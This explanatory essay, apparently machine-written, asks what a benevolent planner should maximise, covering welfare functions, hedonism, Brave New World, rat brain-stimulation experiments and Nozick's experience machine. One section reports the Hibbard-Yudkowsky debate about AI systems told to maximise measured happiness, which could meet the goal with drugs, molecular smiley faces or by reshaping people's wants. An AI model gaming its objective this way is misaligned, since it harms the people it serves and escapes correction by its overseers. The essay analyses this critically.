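# Defining the good for a benevolent planner: happiness, the protection of life, and the worlds they would produce

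## What does it mean to define the good for a benevolent planner?

A benevolent planner is an imagined ruler, human or machine, with the power to arrange society and no aim except the good of the people in it. Philosophers and economists use the figure to isolate the question of what makes one state of society better than another. An answer defines the good that the planner tries to bring about. The best world might be the happiest one, or the one that best protects people from death. Both definitions have obvious appeal, but each seems to lead a powerful enough planner to create a world that most people would reject. A planner who maximizes happiness would keep everyone in a pleasant mood with drugs, and one who protects life would shut everyone away from anything risky or new. Philosophers disagree about whether those worlds refute the definitions.

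### The planner in economics

Economists have given the figure its most exact form. In welfare economics, the part of the subject that compares whole states of society, a "social planner" has an aim that economists write as a function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice* gives the standard formula, which goes back to Abram Bergson and Paul Samuelson:

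W(U₁(x), …, Uₙ(x))

Here x is a state of society, Uᵢ(x) is a number for how well person i fares in that state, and W combines the n numbers into a single score. The planner maximises W by choosing the possible state with the highest score. Samuelson wrote in 1954 that, given enough knowledge, one could always find the best decision by "scanning over all the attainable states of the world" and choosing the best one.

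Values determine W, while the political, economic and physical environment determines which actions are feasible. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) takes this distinction from welfare economics. A definition alone is therefore not enough to predict what world a planner would build. Two planners with the same W but different tools may build quite different societies.

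Economists mostly try to make W express the values of the society they study, whereas philosophers argue that W ought to have certain properties whatever the members of society think. Manski (2025) draws this contrast in *What is the general Welfare?* and is critical of the philosophers. The planner in ethical arguments follows the philosophers' approach. The method also has precedent in economics, since Samuelson held that an economist may properly trace the consequences of a value judgement without sharing it.

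This report takes Samuelson's 1954 remark from *Make Economics Policy-Relevant* (Holcombe, 2019), which quotes it to criticize economists for designing policies for an "omniscient benevolent dictator" when no government is omniscient, benevolent or a dictator. For example, a tax on pollution is optimal only if it equals the harm the pollution does to others, and no official can observe that amount. The criticism seems right as a warning about policy advice, but it is a much weaker objection to the ethical thought experiment, where the planner is deliberately unrealistic. When a real ruler makes people miserable, one can blame cruelty, ignorance, corruption or a weak civil service. The benevolent planner has none of these faults, so if the resulting society is still bad, the trouble must lie in the planner's aim or in the fact that anyone holds such power.

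### Good for a person, and good overall

Something can be good for a person without making the world better. Heathwood's encyclopedia entry *Hedonism* gives the example of an undeserving person who receives a benefit, which improves his life but perhaps not the world. W. D. Ross, an early twentieth-century British philosopher, imagined two universes with equal amounts of virtue, vice, pleasure and pain. In one, the virtuous are happy and the vicious miserable, and in the other the reverse is true. Ross thought that hardly anyone would hesitate to call the first universe better. Philosophers use the word well-being for how well a life goes for the person who lives it. A planner needs a theory of well-being and a rule for judging how good a world is from the well-being of the people in it. On Ross's view, the planner also needs something further, such as justice.

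The rule for combining people's well-being can change which outcome a planner prefers, even when the levels of well-being stay the same. Suppose that two people could have well-being of 1 and 9, or of 4 and 5. A planner who adds the numbers prefers the first pair, by 10 to 9. A planner who dislikes inequality can count each further unit of a person's well-being for less than the one before, for instance by adding square roots, and then prefers the second pair, by about 4.24 to 4. At the extreme, a planner considers only the worst-off person and prefers the second pair because 4 is more than 1. *Utilitarian or Quantile-Welfare Evaluation of Social Welfare?* (2025) describes this last rule as the limiting case of inequality aversion and credits it to John Rawls, though Rawls applied it to goods such as income and opportunity, not to well-being.

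Total and average happiness can rank two populations differently only when the populations differ in size. For example, 1,000 people at a happiness level of 7 have a higher average than 2,000 people at a level of 6, but a lower total (7,000 against 12,000). A planner who can influence births must therefore know whether to raise the total or the average.

A thing has final value if it is good for its own sake, and instrumental value if it is good as a means to something else. Medicine has instrumental value because it brings health or relief. If a planner could supply them without medicine, nothing would be lost. Much of the dispute over the planner's world is about whether friendship, knowledge and adventure also have only instrumental value.

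### Three theories of well-being

Hedonism is the view that only pleasant and unpleasant experience makes a life better or worse for the person living it. The pleasures include those of food and sex, but also of falling in love, solving a problem and reading a novel. Jeremy Bentham, the English reformer who founded modern utilitarianism, appears to have thought that the value of a pleasure in itself depends on its intensity and duration, not its source. One argument for hedonism is that it is hard to see how someone benefits from friends, learning and great art if she enjoys none of them. The best-known case against it is Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imagined device that gives its users any experience they like, none of it real.

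Preference satisfaction is the view that a person's life goes well to the extent that they get what they want, whether or not they ever find out. A mother who wants her child to be alive and happy has what she wants if the child is thriving abroad, even if she wrongly believes the child has died. She would feel better if the child had died and she wrongly believed the child was alive. A hedonist, who counts only her feelings, has to say that she would then be better off.

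On an objective list view, several things are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. Lists commonly include knowledge, friendship, achievement and the appreciation of beauty, and nearly always happiness. Holders of this view can easily explain what a contented but ignorant and friendless person lacks. They have more trouble with a hermit who sincerely wants no friends and would not enjoy having them, because they must still say that the hermit is missing something.

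### An invented town

The following numbers are made up. A planner governs a town and can leave it as it is, put a mood-lifting drug in the water, or enclose it so that nobody faces a serious risk. Happiness runs from 0 to 10, and the last column is average happiness multiplied by average length of life.

| Life in the town | Average happiness | Average years lived | Happiness × years |
|---|---|---|---|
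| Ordinary | 6.5 | 80 | 520 |
| Drugged | 9.5 | 80 | 760 |
| Guarded | 6 | 95 | 570 |

A planner who maximises happiness would drug the town, while one who maximises length of life would guard it, so neither considers ordinary life the best world. If the drug were unavailable, the happiness planner would also guard the town, because fifteen extra years at a happiness of 6 outweigh the loss of half a point in each of the other eighty.

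That agreement is more fragile than the table suggests, because it assumes that a year at any level above 0 is worth adding. If 5 is the neutral point, at which a year is neither good nor bad for the person, the scores become 120 for ordinary life, 360 for drugged life and 95 for guarded life, so the happiness planner prefers ordinary life to guarded life. The preference switches at a neutral point of about 3.3. The table also follows a given set of people through their lives. If the town always houses exactly 1,000 people, longer lives leave room for fewer births, and the town's total happiness in any one year is 6,500 with ordinary life and 6,000 with guarded life. The drug comes first in all of these calculations, so the case against the happiness planner does not depend on which calculation we choose.

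### The objection in steps

Most people who look at the table will think that something has gone wrong. The unacceptable-world objection turns that reaction into an argument. Let D be any definition of the good and W the world to which it leads:

1. If D is right, then the possible world that scores highest on D is the best one.
2. The possible world that scores highest on D is W.
3. W is not the best possible world.
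4. So D is wrong.

The argument is valid, so anyone who accepts the three premises must accept the conclusion. Premise 1 is nearly true by definition. Premise 2 is a factual claim about what is possible and what it would produce. Premise 3 is a value judgement, and a more modest one than critics tend to make. It requires only that some other possible town would be better than the drugged town, which need not be horrible or even worse than the towns people live in now. The conclusion counts against hedonism as a complete account of the good, but happiness could still be one good among several.

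Defenders have four replies.

*The planner would not build W.* This reply denies premise 2. A writer on the economics site Econlib reports that critics of utilitarianism often describe something horrible, such as war or slavery, and ask the reader to assume that it raises total happiness. He responds that it would almost certainly lower it. Someone might likewise doubt that a drugged town could keep its water clean or its children fed. That is a serious objection to any actual proposal to drug a town. But the 9.5 in the table already includes such effects by stipulation, and a critic can grant that no existing drug would achieve that and ask about a better one. A definition of the good has to hold for possible worlds as well as likely ones, so this reply mostly leaves the question open.

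*W is best after all.* Here the defender denies premise 3 and has to explain why so many people accept it. *Hedonism* collects several explanations that hedonists have offered. People who get pleasure from art every time they attend to it may come to think that art is good in itself, when it is only a very reliable means to pleasure. They may confuse a life that is admirable or beautiful with one that is good for the person living it. Or evolution may have favoured creatures that believe in goods other than pleasure, whether or not such goods exist. These explanations don't prove that the common judgement is mistaken, but they give reasons to trust it less. How much less depends on how far we should trust intuitions in general.

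*D needs amending.* The defender accepts that the argument succeeds against D and proposes a related definition. John Stuart Mill, answering the charge that Bentham's view was fit for swine, added quality to intensity and duration. He held that the pleasures of the intellect are worth more in themselves than equally strong and lasting pleasures of sensation. Fred Feldman, a contemporary American philosopher, has worked out versions in which a pleasure can count for more if what the person is pleased about is true or deserves that pleasure. Critics since G. E. Moore have doubted whether Mill's view is still hedonism. Whether or not it is, an amended definition has its own highest-scoring world, and the objection can be raised again about that world.

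*D is right, but nobody may impose it.* A defender of D can grant that W is the best world and still condemn the planner who builds it. The defender rejects the idea, never stated in the four steps, that whoever knows what is best may bring it about. This reply appeals to a constraint, a limit on what anyone may do to people that holds even when breaking it would produce more good. In a 1953 passage that Manski quotes, the economist Clifford Hildreth suggested fitting something similar into the formula by treating ethically undesirable states as unachievable and ranking only the rest. Frey and Stutzer (2006) give a political version in *Should National Happiness be Maximized?* They oppose maximising aggregate happiness by direct intervention, and want happiness research to improve the processes through which people express their preferences and pursue their own idea of the good life. This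 reply does not help anyone who thinks the drugged town would be a poor outcome even if every resident had asked for the drug.

### Wrong definition, wrong measure, no right to rule

A well-meaning planner may produce a bad result for any of three reasons, and the unacceptable-world objection concerns only one of them.

Suppose the planner of the invented town judges happiness by questionnaire, and the drug makes people tick 9.5 without feeling any better. The town then fails by the hedonist's own standard. The measure failed, but the definition may still be sound. A benevolent planner has no wish to cheat but can still mistake a high score for happiness. The danger is greater with real governments, because the people who produce the figures have interests in them. *Happiness and Public Policy* (Stutzer, 2019) rejects a rule of maximising measured well-being partly because officials would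 have incentives to manipulate the indicators.

Suppose that the measure is perfect and the residents really do feel wonderful. If the town still seems worse than some alternative, either the definition is wrong because happiness is not all that matters, or the planner had no right to drug a whole town without asking. One way to tell which is to change the story so that each resident, well informed and under no pressure, chooses the drug. If the objection then disappears, it was to the planner's power, and if it remains, it is to the definition. The test is imperfect because anyone who counts self-government as a final good will say that the voluntary town is also a better town, so for them changing the procedure also changes the outcome.

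### Why the definitions agree on small improvements

For most practical purposes, a government today could pick any of these definitions and do much the same things. Suppose the invented town gets a clean water supply, which raises average happiness to 6.6 and average life to 81 years. The happiness score goes from 520 to about 535, the life planner gains a year, residents get something they want, and healthier children learn more at school. Money, education and health are useful for almost anything that anyone has proposed as good in itself, and people mostly want and enjoy the things on the usual lists. But *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) calls this agreement "a contingent fact about our world".

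A maximising planner will give up any amount of a good that its definition leaves out for the smallest gain in the goods it includes, unless the omitted good helps produce them. With ordinary tools, such trade-offs seldom arise. A happiness planner builds schools and parks, because knowledge and friendship are among the most efficient ways of making people happy. Once it can produce the mood directly, schools and parks become an inefficient way to do so, and it keeps them only if they still add to happiness. Similarly, a life planner begins with vaccines and safer roads, which hardly anyone opposes, and has to restrict mountaineering, travel and unfamiliar food only when the easy ways of saving lives have run out.

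Agreement over vaccines and water pipes is therefore poor evidence about which definition is right, since supporters of every definition would have predicted it. The definitions differ in cases where a planner can increase one good by reducing the others, and most of those cases are worlds nobody has lived in.

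## What world would a planner build by maximising happiness?

In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), Jeremy Bentham argued that legislators should aim at pleasure and the avoidance of pain, and explained how to measure both. A planner who took his measures literally, and had enough power, would start by improving people's living conditions. It would then use drugs and conditioning to change how they feel and what they want, then stimulate their brains directly, and finally replace them with beings that produce more pleasure from the same resources.

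### Bentham's measures

Bentham held that the value of a pleasure by itself, to one person, depends on its intensity, its duration, how certain it is and how soon it will come. He added two measures for judging the act that produces the pleasure, which are fecundity, the chance that more pleasures will follow, and purity, the chance that pains will not. His seventh measure is extent, the number of people the act affects. To judge an act, a legislator adds up the pleasures it would bring each person, subtracts the pains, and then adds the results for everyone affected. Bentham did not expect anyone to do the whole sum before every decision, but he thought that the closer people came to doing so, the more exact their judgements would be.

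The source of a pleasure matters only through fecundity (the chance that more pleasure will follow) and purity (the chance that pain will not). Bentham noted that, strictly speaking, these are properties of the act and not of the pleasure. In his part of *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), the Australian utilitarian philosopher J. J. C. Smart shows what follows from this by comparing poetry with push-pin, a simple children's game. A hedonist can prefer poetry because readers seldom tire of it and because it makes them more sensitive to other people. But these are reasons to expect more pleasure later, and they would no longer count for much if a planner had an easier way to produce that pleasure.

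A natural way to read Bentham is to multiply a pleasure's intensity, duration and certainty, though he gives no formula for combining them. In an invented example, a concert gives a listener 4 units of pleasure an hour for two hours and succeeds three times in four, so its expected yield is 6 units. If it uses 3 units of resources, it yields 2 units of pleasure per unit of resources. A device that gives 8 units an hour for two hours, never fails and uses 1 unit of resources yields 16. A planner with a limited budget would close the concert hall, unless concerts add to happiness in some way that the device cannot.

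### Better conditions, then drugs and conditioning

The planner would first relieve hunger, illness and bad housing, as any decent government would. But a healthy, well-fed person with good friends may still be anxious or bored, and better public services will do little about that. The planner can then increase happiness by changing the person instead of their surroundings.

Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932) imagines a society built to maximise happiness. Its World State grows embryos in bottles and sorts them into five castes, from Alphas, who will manage things, to Epsilons, whose intelligence it stunts with chemicals so that they will be content with menial work. Nurses show picture books and roses to Delta babies, then set off sirens and electric shocks when the babies reach for them. Recordings teach sleeping children to be glad of their caste, for example by telling Betas that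 Alphas have to work much harder. Soma, a drug that soothes and pleases without a hangover, relieves any discontent that remains. When a riot breaks out at a hospital, the police spray soma vapour into the crowd.

Conditioning makes people want only what they are going to get, and soma makes them feel well whether or not they have what they want. Most residents do not complain, because the two together leave them very little to complain about.

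In *Brave New World*, John, known as the Savage, grew up on a reservation in New Mexico with his mother, Linda, a World State citizen stranded there. He learned to speak about his feelings by reading Shakespeare. When Linda returns to London, she takes the drug soma almost continuously. Her doctor admits that it will kill her within a month or two, but says that in another sense it is lengthening her life, because a soma holiday feels like an eternity. A planner who measured pleasure by how long it felt might well agree with him, while one who counted years of life would take the drug away.

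After Linda's death, John tries to stop a distribution of soma, and the police bring him before Mustapha Mond, the World Controller for Western Europe. Mond has read Shakespeare and once did original work in physics, but he accepts the loss of great art and free science in exchange for comfort and order. He argues that tragedy needs instability, while his people are safe, well and never want what they can't have. He adds that contentment looks shabby beside a struggle against misfortune because it has none of the drama. John replies that he wants poetry, danger, freedom, goodness and sin. Mond tells him that he is claiming the right to be unhappy, along with old age, disease, hunger and constant fear about tomorrow, and John says he claims them all.

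John's answer damages hedonism less than its fame suggests. He may choose hardship for himself, but it does not follow that a world with cancer and hunger is better for everyone else, and his own attempt to live by his choice ends in suicide. Mond's remark about contentment also gives a reason to distrust readers' dislike of the World State, since they meet it in a novel and novels need conflict. But Mond's defence is not hedonist. He calls the loss of art and science a sacrifice, which concedes that they were worth something. A strict hedonist would have to say that nothing is lost once nobody misses them and everyone feels at least as good.

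The World State is an impure example because it aims at stability as much as happiness. It teaches Deltas to hate flowers because a love of nature creates no work for factories, and to love country sports because these use up transport and equipment. It also suppresses scientific discoveries that might disturb the social order. Mond defends the castes by describing an experiment in which the Controllers settled Cyprus with 22,000 Alphas and no one else. Within six years, a civil war had killed 19,000 of them. His argument is about keeping order with the workers and machines he has. A planner who cared only about happiness, and had better machines, might need no Epsilons. It also would not settle for a society in which clever misfits such as Bernard Marx are miserable until the authorities exile them to an island. Readers who recoil from the castes and the shocks may therefore be reacting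 to things that a happiness planner would drop.

### Would the pleasure last?

Today's drugs mostly do not make people lastingly happy, so a planner maximising happiness would not add them to the water supply. People who take opioids regularly need larger doses to get the same effect, and often feel worse without the drug than they did before they started. In Bentham's terms, the pleasure is intense but short and impure. The pleasure of other good fortune, such as a new house or a higher salary, also tends to fade as people get used to it.

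In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom (2020) argue that pleasure is hard to sustain because evolution shaped pleasure and pain to make our ancestors reproduce, not to make them happy. Hunger regulates the pleasure of eating, and boredom and tolerance reduce the pleasure of anything repeated. But these mechanisms are features of particular brains, and a planner with enough knowledge could look for a way around them. Experiments on rats in the 1950s suggested that such a way might exist.

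James Olds and Peter Milner, working at McGill University in Montreal, discovered by accident that a rat would seek out electrical stimulation of its brain. In a 1956 *Scientific American* article, reprinted in HedWeb's *James Olds*, Olds wrote that an electrode had missed its target in the rat's midbrain. Whenever the rat went to one corner of a large box, the experimenters gave its brain a mild shock, and the rat kept going back. They then starved it for 24 hours and put it in a T-shaped maze with food at the end of both arms. The rat learned to go halfway down the right arm, where it received the current, and never went on to the food.

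Researchers next let rats operate the current themselves. *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (Olds and Milner, 1954) reported that a rat would press a lever for stimulation alone. NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954* describes the rate as comparable to the rate for natural rewards, but later rates were much higher. After the first hour in the box, a rat that received no current pressed the pedal about five times an hour or less. *Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) reports that the rate reached 7,000 an hour with an electrode in the most effective part of the brain. Well-fed rats crossed an electrified grid for more stimulation, and put up with far more painful shocks to their feet than hungry rats would endure for food.

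Findings on tolerance are mixed and depend on where the electrode is. Rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain, kept stimulating themselves at the same rate for an hour a day over as many months as Olds tested them. One stimulated itself more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed at the same rate. With an electrode further forward, a rat that pressed 1,000 times in a single daily hour pressed only about 1,000 times in a whole day when it had the pedal for 24 hours, so it seems to have had enough. *Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine Neurons in the Substantia Nigra* (2013) reports no satiety in mice that pressed a lever to switch on a laser, which activated a particular group of their brain cells. Even with drugs, tolerance does not extend to every effect. *Heroin and its metabolites* (2023) cites research in which morphine kept its ability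 to boost self-stimulation in rats over several weeks of increasing, intermittent doses.

It is less clear that the rats enjoyed the current. The rate of pressing measures how hard an animal will work for it, and Olds put "desire" in quotation marks when he described it. He did rule out one alternative, that a rat in a small box had fallen into a compulsive habit. Rats also learned a maze to reach the pedal, and over four days their average time on the first run of the day, before they had received any current that day, fell from over 100 seconds to 12. But people can crave a cigarette they barely enjoy, and rats may crave the current in the same way. The experiments are good evidence that stimulation can displace food as a goal without wearing off, and weaker evidence that it produces lasting pleasure. A hedonist planner would have to establish that it does before implanting electrodes in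 the town's residents.

The objection about tolerance thus depends on the technology available, and explains only why the planner would not stop at existing drugs.

### The man at the electrodes

Smart imagined a human version of the rats' case. A bald man has several electrodes in his skull, including one for the pleasure of sex, one for eating and one for drinking. Automatic factories do most of the work, nobody is ill or poor, and people spend their free hours pressing a switch to stimulate their brains. Smart's first reaction was that ethical planning surely ought not to end there. He then considered how a hedonist could reply.

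The obvious objection is that the pleasure would not lead to other pleasures. The man might neglect everything else, as the rats neglected food, and if everyone did so the human race might die out. Smart grants this, then supposes instead that the man does his full share of work at the office or factory, comes home to a few contented hours at the electrodes, and suffers no ill effects. The pleasure is now so great and so easy to repeat that it doesn't matter if it leads to no others. Smart concludes that a pure hedonist would have to call this a satisfactory society, and even the one that humanity has been striving for.

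The man at the electrodes is a cleaner test than the World State, because the only thing left to object to is the life itself. He has no master, no caste and no false beliefs about his situation. A user of Nozick's experience machine may think that she is climbing a mountain, but this man knows that he is at home with a switch.

Smart is sure that the man at the electrodes is contented and enjoys himself, but thinks the word "happy" requires something more. To call someone happy is partly to approve of his state and to be content with the idea of being in it oneself. We may know that we would be perfectly contented at the electrodes from tomorrow onwards and still hate the prospect today. Smart had the opposite experience when he bought a ticket for a mountain cable car. He knew he would soon wish he were off it, but he would have been annoyed if the clerk had refused to sell him one.

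If Smart is right about what "happiness" means, an instruction to maximise it is incomplete, because someone must also decide which enjoyments deserve approval. Two utilitarians who disagree about that may recommend very different worlds. Smart thought no further argument could settle such a disagreement, which he saw as a difference in ultimate attitude. Bentham's planner avoids this difficulty by counting only pleasure, but it then has to build the room with the switch.

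Aiming for contentment instead would not help. Smart takes contentment to be roughly the absence of unsatisfied desires, and points out that a stone has no unsatisfied desires. A planner whose only goal was to reduce them could keep everyone unconscious.

### Replacing the people

Bentham's measures do not require the pleasure to be human. Smart wrote that if a contented sheep is as good as a contented philosopher, we ought ideally to reduce the human population by contraception and keep just enough people to protect and feed many millions of sheep. The same reasoning would lead from sheep to fish and from fish to beetles. Smart did not think this was worth worrying about, because nobody would ever get such a plan adopted.

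Shulman and Bostrom think that computers could make this a practical question. They use the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being, and suggest that conscious digital minds could be such beings. They assume that a suitably built machine could be conscious, which is not certain. The extreme case is hedonium, hypothetical matter arranged to yield as much pleasure as possible for the resources used. It would need memory, friends or a personality only where these added to the pleasure.

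The case for replacing humans with digital minds rests on how many more minds the same energy could support. Shulman and Bostrom consider the possibility that the energy needed to sustain one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year. A month of human life would then use as much energy as 120 months of digital life. If every resident of the invented town of 1,000 people is drugged to a happiness of 9.5, the town's total is 9,500 in any one year. The same energy would support 120,000 digital minds for that year. At a happiness of 1 each, their total would be 120,000. If 0 is the point at which existence is neither good nor bad, their total would exceed the drugged town's at any average above about 0.08.

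In this example no digital mind is as happy as a human resident, and the digital minds have more total happiness because there are so many of them. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the paper fails to distinguish one being who outweighs a human from a crowd that does. The distinction matters for a planner who maximises average happiness and so has no reason to create a crowd at level 1. But Shulman and Bostrom also give reasons to think that single minds could be much happier than ours. A designer could leave out boredom and tolerance, and pleasures might also be far more intense. An animal that stays in a fire for a few moments can lose every future chance to reproduce, while no single meal gains it nearly as much, so there was more evolutionary pressure for extreme pain than for extreme pleasure.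 If such minds are possible, maximising average happiness would also favour replacing humans with them.

The step from electrodes to replacement requires a premise beyond hedonism. A hedonist can hold that only feelings make a life go well and also accept Jan Narveson's slogan, quoted by Shulman and Bostrom, that "morality is about making people happy, not making happy people." A planner that held both views would still install the electrodes, but would have no reason to create digital minds for the sake of their pleasure. An objection to the slogan is that, taken strictly, it removes any moral reason to limit climate change for the sake of people not yet born.

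Shulman and Bostrom propose a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99 per cent of resources and humans get 0.01 per cent, rather than the human extinction that a simple utilitarian sum implies. On a total view, this is about 99.99 per cent as good as giving the digital minds everything. Because they expect such minds to create enormous wealth, they think it might also be over 90 per cent as good for humans as keeping everything. The compromise is attractive to anyone who is unsure what is good or has to negotiate. But a planner who is certain that total happiness is the only good and faces no opposition would refuse it, because the last 0.01 per cent could also go to happier minds. The problem extends beyond hedonism, since Shulman and Bostrom find ways that super-beneficiaries could exist under most of the popular theories of well-being.

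### Pleasure, satisfaction and smiles

In these examples the planner knows what people feel. A planner who has to learn it from their behaviour may end up maximising something else. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, gave critics a concrete proposal to argue about in *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001). He suggested that machines could first learn to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build what they had learned into more intelligent machines as basic values, so that human happiness rewarded the machines and unhappiness penalised them. He compared the aim to a mother's love for her children. He also warned against reducing it to one number, because a machine that maximised average happiness might benefit from the deaths of unhappy people.

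Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, answered on a mailing list in May 2003 that such a machine would be satisfied by "euphoride", an imaginary drug that produces happiness, or by a vast number of tiny mannequins with the right faces and voices. These are objections to different parts of the proposal, though they are often treated as one. People on euphoride might feel pleasure, so a hedonist could welcome that outcome. The mannequins would feel nothing, so no hedonist would want a world full of them. They show that the machine's measure of happiness is faulty, whether or not happiness is the good.

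Hibbard (2003) replied that an intelligent machine would build a model of the world that connected happiness with family life, friends, freedom and meaningful work, and unhappiness with drug addiction. He wrote that he loved the sound of happiness in his wife's voice but had never considered replacing her with a doll and a tape recording. Hibbard fairly describes how happiness and its causes are connected now. But a planner that maximised happiness would use any method that produced it with fewer resources, however well it understood the existing causes.

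In *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2005) changed his earlier target. He proposed that machines value long-term life satisfaction over immediate pleasure and give priority to the least happy. The machine would keep counting people after death, at the lowest possible score, so that it had no incentive to kill the miserable. He also wanted machines to keep relearning what human happiness looks like.

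In a 2006 draft chapter, Yudkowsky developed the mannequin example into a better-known one, asking whether Hibbard's machine would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces. Hibbard (2006) replied in *Reply to AIRisk* that the question is contradictory, because it assumes a machine clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley face from a human face.

The reply wrongly assumes that a machine able to tell two things apart would also care about the difference. A machine could recognise that a molecular smiley face is not a person smiling and still have values that count both as smiles. Yudkowsky (2006) argued that the machine is its code, so it does not look the code over and send it back if there is a mistake. He later developed the point in *Magical Categories*, with the example of engineers who train a machine on photographs of smiles, frowns, cats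 and boats. A rule that includes molecular smiley faces fits those photographs as well as a rule that excludes them, so the machine cannot learn from them which rule the engineers intended. Even if it did learn exactly what they mean by a smile, Yudkowsky added, it could still fix human faces into permanent smiles and copy them.

Whether a real machine would go wrong in this way depends on how people train it and whether they can still correct it. Hibbard proposed continual relearning as a way to keep correcting the machine. Yudkowsky thought the same problem would recur, because the machine could mass-produce things that resembled people agreeing that they were happy.

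In June 2006 Robin Lee Powell, another member of the mailing list, asked Hibbard about the harder case, in which the feelings are real. He wanted to know what would stop the machine from finding the pleasure centres in people's brains and leaving them switched on. Hibbard (2006) answered that most people would not recognise this as long-term life satisfaction. Powell had already suggested that the machine could switch on the "satisfaction centers" instead. Hibbard replied that satisfied people are active, have love and meaningful work in their lives, and share intelligent conversation.

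With that answer he concedes more than he seems to have noticed. A planner might produce satisfaction directly, as Powell said, if it is a feeling or a judgement about one's life. But if nobody counts as satisfied without love, work and conversation, then these are part of the definition of the good, and the planner is no longer maximising happiness as a state of mind.

Hibbard (2012) conceded in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* that a machine that valued life satisfaction would modify people so that it could satisfy them more easily. He still thought the smiley-face argument was mistaken, but called it moot now that he had admitted the real error. Unlike that argument, his concession holds even if the machine recognises satisfaction perfectly, because the machine could still lower what people ask of life. The World State does this when it raises an Epsilon who has no wish to read and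 is satisfied without books.

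## Do drugged and simulated lives show that happiness is not the good?

Smart's man at the electrodes enjoys himself every evening, but people who think he spends his evenings poorly may object only to the monotony. Robert Nozick's experience machine avoids this objection because it gives its user the experiences of a full and varied life, including effort, friendship and success, without the actual events. If a person in the machine still lacks something good, then a planner who maximises happiness misses it.

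### Two versions of the machine

In *The Experience Machine*, an extract from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) imagined a person floating in a tank with electrodes on her brain. Neuropsychologists stimulate her brain so that she thinks she is writing a great novel or making a friend. She picks two years of experiences from a large library, and when they end she leaves the tank for ten minutes or ten hours to choose the next two years. While in the tank, she believes that everything is really happening. Everyone else can plug in too, so she need not stay out to look after them.

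Nozick expected readers to refuse the experience machine, and gave three reasons. We want to do things, not just have the experience of doing them. We want to be a certain sort of person, but someone who has been in the tank for years is neither brave nor cowardly, kind nor unkind. And the machine confines us to a world no deeper than people can make. He then imagined more machines to supply what the first one lacks. One would turn its users into whatever sort of person they wanted to be, and another would produce in the world any result they would have produced. He thought we would still object, because the machines would be living our lives for us.

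In Nozick's later version, in *The Examined Life* (1989), the user enters the machine for the rest of her life, without breaks. Friendly beings from another galaxy provide it, an optional random device adds uncertainty, and she will not remember having plugged in. These changes remove reasons for refusing that a hedonist could share. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, 9 per cent of the people who refused the 1974 machine in one survey said something like "getting out every two years would be depressing". Nozick also clarified that he was asking whether life in the machine would be the best life or tie for best, not whether it would be better than a life of torture. He had no objection to a short visit.

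He added an example that does not involve a machine. Few of us would wish our children a very satisfying life that depended on deceptions they never discovered. Critics would only pretend to admire their work, their partner would be unfaithful and their own children would detest them.

### What would a refusal prove?

Even if nearly everyone refuses to plug into the experience machine, it doesn't follow that a good life contains more than happiness. Silverstein (2000), in *In Defense of Happiness*, points out that the argument for this conclusion uses "matters" in two senses. The refusals suggest that more than how our lives feel matters to us, in the sense that we care about it, but the conclusion requires that it matter in the sense of making our lives go better. For example, nearly everyone wants wealth, yet some people live well without it.

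A critic of hedonism may answer that we want wealth only as a means, while we want contact with reality for its own sake. Silverstein therefore imagines tobacco companies adding a chemical to cigarettes that makes most of the world crave smoking for its own sake. The smokers don't enjoy it and refuse a cure, but their craving does not make smoking good for them.

The deduction fails, but Nozick did not rely on it. He wrote that we desire contact with reality because it is important, and that it is important whether or not we desire it. Bramble (2016), in *The Experience Machine*, restates the argument with no premise about desire: plugging in would not be best for a person, hedonism implies that it would be, so hedonism is false. This is the unacceptable-world objection applied to a single life. Nozick's question about what we would choose only helps readers judge whether the machine life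 is best.

The Encyclopedia supports that judgement with an inference to the best explanation. It proposes that the best explanation of why so many people value reality for its own sake may be that reality has final value. This version of the argument can survive the tobacco example, because the chemical explains the craving better than any value in smoking does. But the argument depends on rival explanations being worse, and since about 2010 several philosophers have run experiments to test whether something else explains the refusals.

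### Attachment to the life one has

One rival explanation is status quo bias, the tendency to prefer things as they are just because they are that way. In *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, Felipe De Brigard (2010) tested it by reversing the story, asking people to imagine learning that they had spent their lives in an experience machine and could now disconnect. If they valued reality, they should have wanted to leave.

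When their real life was in a maximum-security prison, 87 per cent chose to stay in the machine, and when it was the life of a millionaire in Monaco, 50 per cent did. De Brigard concluded that people dislike giving up the life they know, whether it is real or virtual. The prison figure comes from only 24 people, three of whom chose reality. The Encyclopedia reports that 13 per cent chose reality but does not mention the prison, which makes the reversal look more dramatic than it was.

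Basil Smith (2011) criticised the small groups, the lack of detail about procedure and a mismatch in how the two stories treat relationships. Someone who stays in a familiar life to keep her friends may be acting sensibly rather than from bias. Weijers (2018) set out to test this possibility in *Experience machine experiments*. Smith also ran his own version on a more varied group in two countries. About 71 per cent stayed in the machine, against 59 per cent in de Brigard's closest equivalent, so the basic finding does not seem peculiar to students. Smith objected more broadly that nobody filling in a questionnaire is in the state of mind of someone who really faces the choice. That is true, but it counts equally against the judgements of Nozick's readers.

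A harder problem for de Brigard is that reversing the story only moves the bias to the other side, because the machine is now the life people already have. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), Dan Weijers tried to remove the bias from both sides. He surveyed first-year marketing and philosophy students, giving each student one of seven scenarios. Of the 79 given Nozick's 1974 version, 66 (84 per cent) preferred reality.

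Another group of about 80 read about a stranger called Boris, who has just learned that he has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, without noticing the switches. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must now choose one permanently, and will forget having chosen. Weijers told the students to ignore the effects on other people and to assume that the machine always works. He asked them "what is the best thing for Boris to do for himself", and about 55 per cent chose the machine.

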